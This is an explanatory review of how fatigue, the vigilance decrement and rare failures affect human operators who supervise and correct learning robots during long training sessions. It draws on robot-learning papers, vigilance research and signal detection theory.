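# Operator fatigue, vigilance decrement and workload in long robot supervision sessions

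## What does a person do while supervising a learning robot?

Many robots that handle objects now learn their movements from data instead of following a program that an engineer wrote step by step. The robot learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next action based on what its cameras and joint sensors register. With an untrained policy, the robot fails most of the time. It drops parts, jams plugs against the edge of a socket, or moves its arm aimlessly in a corner of the table. A person therefore sits by the robot while it practises and takes control when an attempt goes wrong, and the person's movements become part of the data the policy learns from.

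A supervision session is a continuous period of supervising a learning robot, and it can last for hours. A takeover is the moment when the person replaces the robot's control with their own, and a correction is what the person does from then until they hand control back. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has long examined how hours of monitoring affect people, but most of the evidence comes from laboratory displays, drones and cars. There is little direct evidence on people who teach robots, so it helps to know exactly what their work consists of before applying findings from those other settings.

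### From the first movement to the reset

Luo, Xu and colleagues describe a widely used form of this work, a system called HIL-SERL, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025). The robot learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. In one task, it has to grasp the connector of a USB cable lying loose on a table, push it into a slot and let go.

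Before the robot starts practising, the operator steers it by hand to gather about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. These examples train a classifier, a small program that recognises a finished task from the camera images. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

The policy moves the arm while the operator watches the arm or its camera views and judges whether the attempt is still making progress. If the gripper has closed on the connector at a bad angle, the policy may let go and grasp again, or it may grind the plug against the slot until time runs out, and the operator has to guess which. To step in, the operator pushes and twists a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that senses movement along six axes, and the robot follows the knob instead of the policy. Once the arm is back in a sensible position, the operator stops and the policy carries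 on. The operator can take over several times in one attempt.

Operators take control of the robot with different hardware. In *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), the operator of a connector-assembly system holds down a button to control the robot with a SpaceMouse. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a foot pedal and a hand-held leader arm. The leader arm's joints move with the robot's, so it is already in the right posture when the operator takes over. Other laboratories use VR controllers.

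The scene must then be reset. In the USB task the operator does this by hand; in others a scripted motion does it, and the set-up of Stranghöner and colleagues resets itself. The operator may also have to check whether attempts were labelled correctly. Zhao and colleagues note that a success classifier that looks accurate beforehand can still make many mistakes during live training, so their operator corrects its labels with the pedal. Stranghöner and colleagues cap an attempt at nine seconds; if an attempt and its reset take fifteen seconds together, the cycle repeats 240 times an hour.

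### Who decides when to take over

In all three systems the person decides, which makes them human-gated. The idea goes back to Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, a method they presented at a robotics conference in 2019. Its predecessor, DAgger, settled by a weighted coin toss at every time step whether the expert's action or the policy's would go to the machine. People steer badly under such conditions, because control that flickers on and off feels like a lag in the steering. Kelly and colleagues gave the expert whole stretches of undivided control instead. The rule is:

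executed action = g × (expert's action) + (1 − g) × (policy's action)

The method adds the expert's actions to the training data only while the expert judges the situation unsafe. In a test with a car that had to weave between simulated stationary vehicles, the expert took control by turning a second steering wheel and gave it back with a button.

This scheme depends entirely on g, which is a person's judgement. In a footnote, Kelly and colleagues call the method unsuitable wherever the expert cannot quickly spot an unsafe situation and react to it. They had dangerous domains in mind, but a tired expert can fail to do this in a safe domain too. The result is takeover delay, the time between the robot needing help and the expert taking over.

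Late takeovers can also affect the method's safety threshold. At each takeover, the software logged the policy's "doubt", a measure of how far several neural networks disagreed about the next action. Kelly and colleagues set the threshold between safe and unsafe at the mean of the last quarter of the log, since those takeovers came from the best-trained policies. In one long session, those takeovers would also come when the operator had worked longest without a break. An operator who had slowed by then would shift the threshold, probably towards tolerating more doubt.

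In HIL-SERL, as in HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over from the robot. HG-DAgger trains the policy to copy the person's corrections, while Luo and colleagues' HIL-SERL uses them for reinforcement learning, so the policy can end up performing better than the person. Corrections still strongly influence training, because they are stored with the demonstrations and half of every training batch comes from that store. Researchers still use both methods as baselines, for example in *ReF-HIL* (2026).

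The alternative is robot-gated supervision, in which the robot or a monitoring program decides when to call the person. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), for example, bases the call on how novel and risky the situation is, within a limited budget of interventions.

### A written rule for stepping in

"Take over when it goes wrong" leaves a lot open, and Zhao and colleagues found that the timing of takeovers strongly affected whether their policies learned at all. An operator who stepped in at every small slip made the policy dependent on help. They therefore wrote down a procedure:

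1. For the first three to five attempts, the operator does the whole task by hand.
2. After that, if the arm goes badly astray, the operator leaves it alone until the attempt times out.
3. If it goes badly astray twice at the same place, the operator steps in on the next attempt, at the earliest point where the error began.
4. After five failures in a row, the operator again does one whole attempt by hand.

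This procedure is harder to follow than it looks. The operator has to watch an obvious failure without intervening, remember where the last one began, decide whether this one counts as the same place, and keep count across attempts. Zhao and colleagues concede that following the procedure strictly is impractical, and they offer it as a guideline. The load on memory could be enough to cause mistakes even when the operator isn't tired. The procedure also makes takeover delay harder to measure, because a long wait may be a lapse of attention or a correct application of step two.

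To keep the comparison between learning methods fair, one operator trained all four methods on any given task, and on three of the eight tasks a single operator did all of the training. (A separate test compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one.) This removes differences between people but not changes in one person over a day. Training took 40 to 65 minutes per task, so four methods add up to between 2 hours 40 minutes and 4 hours 20 minutes. If the operator trained them back to back, they would have been most tired during the last one.

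### Watching, deciding and steering

A person supervising a learning robot watches it, decides whether to intervene, and steers it by hand. Watching requires steady attention and almost no movement. To decide whether to intervene, the person must repeatedly predict whether the policy will recover on its own. Steering requires precise movement along up to six axes, often with a fragile part in the gripper. Stranghöner and colleagues make steering a little easier by locking the SpaceMouse to the few axes that the policy is learning.

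Research on drivers suggests that these jobs tire people in different ways. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) reviews that research and treats the three kinds of fatigue as separate dimensions with different causes in the brain. Its main example is driving with automation, though Chong and Baldwin think the mechanisms may also apply to radar operators and air traffic controllers. Applying them to people who teach robots is an inference, though a natural one.

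Passive fatigue is tiredness from prolonged monitoring with little to do. In one simulator experiment that Chong and Baldwin describe, people supervised a car that steered and held its speed by itself. Their pupils shrank as the drive went on, they reported more mind-wandering at the end, and their responses to a sound task tended to slow. Watching a robot that mostly succeeds is a similar task. Active fatigue is tiredness from prolonged, demanding control, and an hour of threading plugs into slots with a SpaceMouse may well cause it. Deciding falls between the two. It involves no movement, but a rule like the one above requires memory and self-restraint the whole time. Watching may also be demanding, since one school of vigilance research holds that sustained attention is itself hard mental work.

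Sleepiness is the pressure to fall asleep, and it depends mainly on how long a person has been awake and on the time of day. Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity, and it can change within seconds. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection, or the slowing of responses, as a person spends longer on a monitoring task. In laboratory tasks it can appear well within an hour.

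People run these terms together in ordinary speech, but a few cases show how they come apart:

- Ten minutes into training a new policy, a rested operator may be taking over on nearly every attempt. Workload is high, yet the operator is neither tired nor sleepy.
- Two hours later the policy rarely fails. Workload as the operator would describe it may be low, while passive fatigue is high and errors slip past. The operator may still be wide awake in the ordinary sense and perk up as soon as something happens.
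- Someone who slept four hours is sleepy at minute zero, before time on task has had any chance to matter.
- An operator who has spent an hour steering by hand, without much monitoring, may have sore hands and a worn-out head and show no vigilance decrement.

A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. Coffee may relieve an operator's sleepiness but not their boredom, and easier controls do little for someone who rarely uses them.

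The balance between the jobs also shifts during a session. Luo and colleagues and Stranghöner and colleagues both report frequent takeovers at the start and fewer as the policy improves. Kelly and colleagues collected less expert data in their last training round because the car by then avoided trouble on its own. A session that starts as manual work therefore tends to end as monitoring, and the person has the least to do when they have been working the longest. Automatic resets leave them with even less to do, since they remove a regular reason to move.

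The shift does not always go far. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran HIL-SERL as a baseline on five tasks. Its human intervention rate averaged 54 percent, ranging from 39 percent for moving a ring to 77 percent for folding a towel. Whether this rate is a share of time steps or of attempts, the operators were hardly idle. For towel folding, active fatigue looks like the more pressing concern.

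### How long one sitting can last

Reported training times give a rough idea.

| Task | Training time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SSD assembly | 1 h | Luo and colleagues |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 h | Luo and colleagues |
| Cable clipping | 1.25 h | Luo and colleagues |
| RAM card insertion | 1.5 h | Luo and colleagues |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 h | Luo and colleagues |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 h | Luo and colleagues |
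| USB grasp and insertion | 2.5 h | Luo and colleagues |
| Industrial connector insertion | up to 3 h | Stranghöner and colleagues |
| Eight household and precision tasks | 40 to 65 min each | Zhao and colleagues |

These figures are training times, and a team can pause a run, so they do not establish how long anyone sat without a break. A person who trains one policy in a single sitting would supervise for forty minutes to three hours, plus the time for demonstrations. The four motherboard tasks (SSD, RAM card, USB plug and cable clip) total 6.25 hours, a working day for anyone who trains them one after another.

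*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) documents a working day in which 96 two-armed robots learned to pack phones into boxes. The run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with a break from 12:00 to 13:00 while the operators had lunch. The robots therefore ran for 6 hours 53 minutes, including five and a half hours without a scheduled break after lunch. The operators labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, monitored safety and reset the scenes. They did not correct the robots, which learned only from their own successful attempts during this run. An earlier stage of training had used human takeovers to get the policy started.

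Supervision without takeovers still kept the group as a whole busy. The fleet completed 9,834 attempts, about 24 a minute across the floor, with a median length of 3.2 minutes. Operators had to judge each attempt and reset the scene, and a fault interrupted the work every 22 minutes on average. Each operator's workload depends on how many people shared the robots and whether they took turns. Operators no longer steered the robots or made split-second decisions about when to step in. They watched, judged finished attempts and did a great deal of tidying up, a mix of tasks that driving research does not match closely.

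In the earlier stage, when people did correct the robots, adding more robots stopped helping on two tasks and made results worse on a third. *Learning from Fleet Experience* lists people's limited capacity to monitor and intervene as one possible explanation and changes in the data as another, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

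## How and why does attention decline during long monitoring?

Psychologists began to study long monitoring during the Second World War. British radar observers on patrol over the Bay of Biscay spent hours looking for small blips that could indicate German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, yet they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and the test he published in 1948 is still the starting point for research on the vigilance decrement.

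### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler display, a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface like a clock hand, taking one equal step every second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and the watcher had to report it. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, at least 99 of every 100 movements needed no response.

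Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a break in between. Detection dropped after the first half-hour and stayed low, but the break restored it to its starting level. Shalev describes the drop as drastic. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter about the work of tank crews, reports a more modest drop, with accuracy falling by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes and more slowly over the rest of the two hours. A robot supervisor whose accuracy fell by that much would miss roughly one more failure in every ten.

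Mackworth also tried giving people a second task. In one version, they watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made their detection worse overall, but it rose sharply after an hour, when a voice on the phone encouraged them to try harder. In another version, they also watched a display of an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth told them to expect more signals then. This made no difference to detection. It is hard to explain both results simply.

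### How fast does detection fall?

Later experimenters used flashing lights, swinging pointers and simulated radar screens. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted the results of 37 such studies on common graphs. On average, people's detection rate fell by about ten percentage points. Half of that loss came within 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. *Vigilance and Target Detection* contains almost the same figures and credits them to a 1974 publication by Teichner. Kamrud, Borghetti and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, repeat them in a study of brain recordings. The figures probably all come from Teichner, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

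Teichner thought the underlying data poor. Few of the studies recorded how well people could detect the signals before the watch began, so he took each study's best score from the first 30 minutes as its starting level. This probably exaggerates the decline, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck, and later scores will tend to be lower even if nothing has changed. However, many experimenters averaged their results over blocks of 20 or 30 minutes, which hides a steep drop at the start and so understates the decline. The ten points are also an average across studies, a considerable number of which found much larger losses, and about as many smaller ones.

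The losses were larger when the display kept people's eyes busy, as a rotating hand or a swinging pointer does. They were usually largest with a clock hand that swept round continuously and sometimes paused. Teichner attributed the extra loss to tired eyes. The loss also depended heavily on the length of the pause. In a 1963 experiment by Baker, people mostly kept noticing pauses of 0.6 or 0.8 seconds, but their detection of the shortest pauses fell steeply.

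A robot arm moves for most of an attempt, which makes the supervisor's job harder, but its failures usually last longer than a fraction of a second, which helps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, signals become easier to detect as they get longer, up to about four seconds. A plug grinding against the edge of a slot can stay visible for longer than that, but by then the best moment to step in may have passed.

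Some experiments find little or no decline. Teichner found only two usable data sets from simulated radar, and neither showed a decrement. In the 1960s Adams and his associates asked people to monitor 6 to 36 sources at once for several hours, and saw little or no change over time. People missed many signals in those experiments, but they did so from the start. Fisk and Schneider (1981) gave people several hundred practice trials, until detection became automatic, and performance then held steady. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in their review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe a study of mammogram reading in which the readers' ability to detect signs of cancer did not fall.

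The smooth curve of steep early loss followed by a plateau also describes groups better than individuals, who rarely follow it, as Hemmerich and colleagues note. One operator may do well for an hour and then miss two failures in a row, while another's attention may come and go from the first minute. A laboratory that bases session length on the average curve will choose the wrong length for many of its operators.

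Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) are more pessimistic in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, citing a review of monitoring in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work that found performance getting worse within 5 to 15 minutes. The effect sizes, given as partial eta squared, were often above 0.70. Sharpe and colleagues conclude that time on task alone accounts for most of the variation in performance, but that conclusion is too strong. Partial eta squared leaves out the variation that other factors explain and, when the same people take part throughout, usually leaves out stable differences between them too. A high value means that the decline was consistent, but it could still be small.

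### Has the operator stopped seeing failures, or stopped reacting to them?

A robot supervisor who takes over less often late in a session may no longer notice that the robot is in trouble. Alternatively, they may notice and decide to wait. Signal detection theory is a way of telling the two apart. It starts by sorting every decision into one of four outcomes:

- **Hit:** the robot needs help and the operator takes over.
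- **Miss:** the robot needs help and the operator does nothing.
- **False alarm:** the robot would have managed, but the operator takes over anyway.
- **Correct rejection:** the robot would have managed and the operator leaves it alone.

The hit rate, H, is the share of attempts needing help in which the operator takes over. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of attempts *not* needing help in which the operator takes over.

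Suppose each attempt gives the operator some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The evidence is noisy, since a good grasp can look bad from one camera. The amount of evidence follows a bell curve for healthy attempts, and an overlapping bell curve with a higher average for attempts that need help. The operator takes over whenever the evidence passes a cut-off.

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the operator is reluctant to take over. If both curves are normal and equally wide, the two rates are enough to calculate both numbers:

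d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the area under the curve below it. Half the area lies below zero, so z(0.50) is 0. Likewise, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64.

Suppose a laboratory pools the first hours of many supervision sessions and, separately, the last hours. Each pool contains 1,200 attempts, of which 200 need help and 1,000 do not. In the first hours, operators take over in 180 of the 200 attempts that need help (a hit rate, H, of 0.90) and in 50 of the 1,000 that do not (a false-alarm rate, F, of 0.05). In the last hours, they take over in only 150 of the 200 that need help, so H falls to 0.75. How to interpret this drop depends on F in the last hours.

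| Situation | Hits (of 200) | False alarms (of 1,000) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | 180 | 50 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Last hours: operators more reluctant | 150 | 15 | 2.84 | 0.75 |
| Last hours: operators less able to tell | 150 | 50 | 2.32 | 0.49 |
| Last hours: operators look away one-sixth of the time | 150 | 42 | 2.40 | 0.53 |

If false alarms have dropped to 15 (F = 0.015), d′ has hardly changed. The operators can still tell a failing attempt from a healthy one almost as well as before, but they want more evidence before they act. This may come from experience rather than tiredness, since someone who has watched the policy recover from twenty clumsy grasps has learned that it often can. The operators also make 35 fewer needless takeovers. If the laboratory would rather regain the 30 missing takeovers and accept more needless ones, it can ask the operators to step in sooner.

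If false alarms are still at 50, the operators have become worse at telling the two kinds of attempt apart. Asking them to step in sooner could bring hits back to 180, but with a d′ of 2.32 it would also raise false alarms to about 150, three times as many as at the start. A better camera view or a fresh operator would help more than such an instruction.

In this case c has also risen, from 0.18 to 0.49, although the operators are no more cautious. They still take over in 5 percent of healthy attempts. c measures the criterion's distance from the midpoint between the curves, and that midpoint has moved because the curves are closer together. A rise in c alone therefore does not show that someone has become more reluctant to take over.

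In the last row, the operators are as sharp and as willing to respond as before, but they don't look at the robot at all during one attempt in six. They lose one-sixth of their hits and one-sixth of their false alarms, so the calculated d′ falls even though their performance is unchanged on the attempts they watch. To improve, they would need to watch the attempts they now miss, since better judgement would not help.

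### Does sensitivity really fall?

In many laboratory studies, hits and false alarms decline together. *Vigilance and Target Detection* interprets this mostly as a growing reluctance to report signals, perhaps because people learn during the session how rare signals are. Sensitivity itself seems to decline only under certain conditions, such as when signals are hard to make out, events come quickly, or the task burdens memory.

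Raja Parasuraman drew attention to the last two in a 1979 paper. The event rate is the number of events a person has to inspect per minute, including those that are not signals. When events come faster, people detect fewer signals and respond more slowly, and their performance usually declines more steeply over time. Adding events without adding signals also makes signals a smaller share of what people see, so Parasuraman and others added signals to keep the share constant. Performance was still worse at the faster rate.

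Kamrud and colleagues distinguish monitoring tasks by whether they rely on memory. In some, the normal and abnormal stimuli are visible together, so the person can compare them directly. In others, the person has to remember what normal looks like and compare each new stimulus with that memory.

Robot supervision seems to involve this kind of memory. The operator compares a grasp with remembered good grasps, and the written procedure of Zhao and colleagues adds to the load. The event rate is less clear. *Vigilance and Target Detection* uses five events a minute as an example of a slow rate and thirty as a faster one. If each attempt counts as one event, a robot that makes an attempt every fifteen seconds has a slow rate of four a minute. But the operator has to keep watching throughout each attempt, because the approach, the grasp and the insertion can each go wrong gradually. Teichner had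 the same problem with the sweeping clock hand and decided that any way of counting its events was arbitrary.

Performance depends on how regularly events arrive, as well as how fast. When the intervals are regular, people can rest briefly between events. Scerbo and his colleagues made the intervals irregular, so people had to watch constantly, and they performed worse. Someone supervising a robot has few safe moments to look away, except perhaps during the reset.

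Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity is a change in how willing people are to respond. As Hemmerich and colleagues summarise the argument, people put in less effort and demand more evidence before responding as the task goes on, while their perception stays much the same.

Part of the difficulty is that false alarms are very rare in these experiments. If a person sees 100 harmless events, a second false alarm lowers d′ by 0.27, which is nearly half of the fall from 2.93 to 2.32 in the example above. If there are no false alarms, z has no finite value and the researcher has to substitute a small number for the rate. When a person with almost no false alarms becomes more reluctant to report a signal, hits fall but the false alarm rate has so little room to fall that it appears unchanged, so d′ drops even though sensitivity has not. Teichner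 distrusted these measures so much that he left them out of his analysis.

McCarley and Yamani tried to avoid the problem in 2021 by studying psychometric curves, which plot how often people respond against signal strength. A change in willingness to respond shifts the curve sideways, a loss of sensitivity flattens it, and lapses keep it below 100 percent even for signals that anyone looking would notice. They found all three changes. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies using the same method confirmed only the reduced willingness to respond and the lapses.

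On this evidence, an operator who misses failures late in a session is more likely to have become reluctant to report them, or to have briefly stopped looking, than to have lost the ability to recognise a bad grasp. That ability may still decline when the view is poor or the operator has a lot to remember, but a falling hit rate alone is not enough to show that it has.

### Why would attention fail?

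The most popular explanation is that monitoring drains a person's limited mental resources faster than they recover. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that vigilance is hard and stressful mental work. The best evidence for resource depletion is that more demanding tasks often produce a larger decrement. Lack of sleep also makes the decrement worse, especially when the task is demanding.

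It is unclear what the resource is, and *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) criticises the theory as qualitative and vague at best. One suggestion is glucose, the sugar that active neurons burn, with a reserve of glycogen in neighbouring cells for short bursts of effort. The reserve might explain why low blood sugar doesn't always harm sustained attention, and how a telephone call could revive people who had been watching a clock for an hour. However, a theory with a hidden reserve is difficult to prove wrong. Hemmerich and colleagues want more evidence before anyone treats glucose or glycogen as a cause.

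According to underload theories, by contrast, attention declines because monitoring gives people too little to do. They get bored and either carry on mechanically or think about something else. In some experiments, people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once. People also report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and they often do better when the task becomes more varied. The effect is close to the passive fatigue that Chong and Baldwin describe in drivers.

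However, boredom alone can't explain why people do worse when signals are fainter or events come faster. A simple version of the theory also predicts that a second task should improve detection, but in Mackworth's experiments, waiting for the telephone lowered detection and the aircraft display had no effect. The reports of mind-wandering are ambiguous too, because wandering thoughts may cause people to miss signals, or people may first give up on the task and then let their thoughts wander.

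Thomson and colleagues proposed a third explanation, in which the total amount of mental resources stays constant. In their account, the mind wanders by default, and keeping it on the task requires executive control, the ability to steer one's own thinking. As that control weakens, more of these resources go to other thoughts. The theory explains how someone can be mentally busy and still miss what is in front of them.

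There is little direct evidence for the theory. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study in which people whose detection declined more also tended to lose more executive control, but the correlation was fairly small. Another study found no decline in executive control at all. The theory also doesn't establish why control should weaken, though its proponents suggest that people adopt less effortful strategies once they realise that a signal is unlikely. That explanation makes more sense for someone watching a clock that almost never skips than for an operator in the first half-hour of training, when the robot fails on almost every attempt.

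In the opportunity-cost account of Kurzban and colleagues, the decline is a kind of choice. People weigh the value of staying on the task against the value of whatever else they could be doing, often without being aware of it. As the session goes on, the alternatives come to seem more valuable than the task. This account fits the telephone call very well, since the call made the task matter again without making it easier. It also fits experiments in which rewards improved performance.

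Those improvements were brief, however, and the wartime radar observers missed submarines despite having a very strong incentive to detect them. A more basic problem is that researchers rarely observe the value of the alternatives, so they can explain either result afterward by assuming that the alternatives were attractive if performance fell and dull if it held up. The theory needs an independent measure of that value, or a prediction that other theories don't make.

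Sharpe and colleagues suspect that attention has a biological limit that neither motivation nor good design can remove. They point to rhythmic fluctuations in people's sensitivity and to experienced meditators, whose attention still declines eventually. Caffeine and the drug modafinil reduce the decrement but do not eliminate it. These observations make a limit plausible, though Sharpe and colleagues call the question open. The observations also do not show where the limit lies, and a limit at five minutes would have very different consequences for a robot laboratory than one at three hours.

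### Making the task easier or harder

The theories come apart most clearly when somebody changes the difficulty of the task.

| Explanation | If the task gets harder | If the task gets easier |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Steeper decline | Gentler decline |
| Underload | Gentler decline, provided the extra demand is engaging | Steeper decline |
| Failing control | Steeper decline, because the task has no attention to spare | Gentler decline, because wandering thoughts cost less |
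| Opportunity cost | Steeper if the task is merely more effort, gentler if it is more rewarding | Gentler if it saves effort, steeper if it makes the task duller |

Experiments disagree on whether harder tasks worsen the decrement, partly because "harder" covers very different changes. In the studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review, making targets less visible produced larger decrements, while making them more varied in appearance improved performance. A faint target only adds strain, but variety may add interest. In a robot laboratory, a dim camera image makes targets less visible, while a changing assortment of parts is closer to added variety. The kind of difficulty therefore matters when a manager adds work to keep operators awake.

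Some researchers describe the effects of overload and underload with a single curve, on which performance is best somewhere in the middle. One study found a marked decrement when mental load was low and when it was high, but none at an intermediate level. Later work has not always reproduced this. The idea is sensible but easy to misuse, because unless researchers specify beforehand where the middle lies, they can attribute a bad result on any task to too much load or too little. The middle also differs between people, so a session that is comfortable for one operator may overload another.

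Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, tried to distinguish between the theories. In two experiments, 123 people did a driving-based tracking task while also responding to some stimuli and holding back from others. The gaps between stimuli were sometimes short and sometimes long. Performance should decline when stimuli come quickly if overload is the problem, or when they come slowly if underload is. If people are shifting their attention to wherever it is most useful, one task should get better while the other gets worse, or their willingness to respond should change.

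Performance began to decline at different times on different measures, especially at the faster rates. Rann and Almor conclude that overload, underload and opportunity cost all play a part. They may be right, but a result that supports all three theories gives little reason to prefer one of them. The dual task also lasted only about 12 minutes, and the participants in the first experiment were psychology students aged about 20 who had always practised the detection task on its own first. An experienced operator's performance could change quite differently in the second hour.

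No single theory yet accounts for all of this. Depletion best explains the decline when the signal is faint or the pace is high. It explains sudden recoveries poorly, and these are easier to explain if people had the capacity all along and were not using it. Attention may therefore decline for more than one reason in the same session. For example, an operator may tire from steering in the first hour and get bored in the second.

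### What laboratory tasks leave out

The experiments behind these theories look little like robot supervision. In one task Kamrud and colleagues used, a red circle stands for a city and two white lines stand for aircraft. A new picture appears every two seconds and stays for 0.3 seconds. The person presses a key if the aircraft are on a collision course, which happens in 3.3 percent of the pictures. The person sees 1,600 pictures in a row, over about 53 minutes. Each picture has one right answer, and nothing the person does affects the next one.

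Because a robot moves continuously, its supervisor can't rest briefly between regular events, but does get second chances to notice a problem. Someone who looks away for 0.3 seconds in the aircraft task can miss the signal entirely, while a robot supervisor who looks away as the gripper closes on a plug at the wrong angle may still see the bad angle a second later. Many lapses will therefore lead to longer takeover delays instead of missed failures, and won't show up in a count of hits and misses.

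It is also hard to say when a failure begins. Mackworth knew to the second when his pointer had skipped, but two experienced operators could reasonably disagree about whether a poor grasp already needs help. The laboratory can count at least some of the misses, because the robot visibly fails. But after a takeover nobody can see what the policy would have done, so the laboratory can't count false alarms, which it needs to calculate d′ and c. To estimate the number of false alarms, it would have to let some doubtful attempts run to the end without help, or ask several people to judge recordings afterwards.

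The point at which an operator should take over also changes during the session. A wobble that leads to a dropped part in the tenth minute may be harmless in the ninetieth, because the policy has learned to recover from it. A good operator should take over less readily by then, and doing so may help the robot's training. In Mackworth's test, by contrast, a skip meant the same thing in the second hour as in the first, so growing reluctance to report one could only reduce detections.

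Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish executive vigilance, the ability to decide whether a rare target is present, from arousal vigilance, the ability to react quickly to something that always calls for the same response. Caffeine, exercise and some forms of brain stimulation affect the two differently. Operators in human-gated supervision mostly need executive vigilance, so testing how fast they press a button when a counter starts running would be a poor substitute for testing how well they judge a grasp.

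The most obvious difference is that robot supervisors correct failures by hand, while Mackworth's observers only reported a skip and went back to watching. If monitoring drains a resource that steering also needs, each correction should leave the operator a little worse at spotting the next failure. A correction should make the operator more alert if the problem is boredom. Manual resets might help in a similar way, and they also let the operator set the pace, which improved performance in at least one vigilance experiment. The long studies of drone control and automated driving resemble robot supervision more closely, because their participants sometimes have to take the controls.

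A laboratory could start by using records it may already have to compare takeover delays soon after a correction with delays after long periods of watching. This comparison would need care because corrections cluster early in the session, when the operator is fresh and failures are easy to see.

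## What happens when the robot improves and its mistakes become rare?

In Mackworth's clock test, the pointer skipped about as often in the second hour as in the first. A learning robot, however, fails less often as training succeeds. A new policy may fail on most attempts at first and on one in twenty a few hours later. The operator may then miss a failure because of the hours already worked or because failures have become rare, so a laboratory cannot attribute late misses to tiredness alone.

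The policy probably learns the easy cases first, so the remaining failures may also be harder to spot. By then, the operator has got used to the policy's habits. In some sessions, failures never become rare. They may stay common throughout a task as hard as Lin and colleagues' towel folding.

Research on driving has a similar problem. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews experiments on cars that partly drive themselves, and links the vigilance decrement both to long drives and to how rarely the driver has to act. It cites an analysis of one such vehicle on real roads, which needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour. Many of the simulator experiments it lists staged a single critical event per drive, so they can compare short drives with long ones but cannot show how drivers would have done if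 events had been common.

### Rare targets are easier to miss

Laboratory studies of visual search can vary how rare targets are while keeping the rest of the task the same. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects, a rough imitation of an airport X-ray. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of images that contain a target.

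Experts also miss more when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, half of them with cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in their daily work than in that session.

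The effect can be very large for extremely rare targets. In a baggage-screening game, players found 92 percent of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may exist because rare items can also be hard to recognise. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no low-prevalence effect even in novices, possibly because the search was fairly easy. An operator may therefore keep noticing dropped parts however rare they become, but start to miss slightly crooked grasps.

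Spotting road hazards is closer to robot supervision, because the scene moves and the hazards vary. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed 16 drivers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard. The drivers missed 18.2 percent of hazards when half the clips contained one, and 39.7 percent when only 4 percent did. Each hazard rate was tested in a separate session of about half an hour, on different days and in random order, so time on task cannot explain why the miss rate doubled.

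### Why do people miss rare targets?

One explanation is that people answer too quickly, so someone who has pressed "no target" fifty times in a row may press it again before realising that there was a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested this by letting half of their 20 participants correct their previous answer. Participants without that option missed 10 percent of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 31 percent when only 2 percent did. For those who had it, the rates were 4 and 10 percent respectively. Participants also slowed down after a miss without being told about it, which suggests that they often knew they had made one.

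Fleck and Mitroff conclude that prevalence does not affect errors once people can correct them. This conclusion is too strong, because they tested only ten people per group and the miss rate still more than doubled when targets were rare. Drivers in a study by Kosovicheva and colleagues could also change their answers, yet they missed 34.1 percent of rare hazards, compared with 18.0 percent of common ones. Haste is also less likely to cause misses in human-gated supervision, because an operator who sees nothing wrong does nothing and has no "all is well" key to press by habit.

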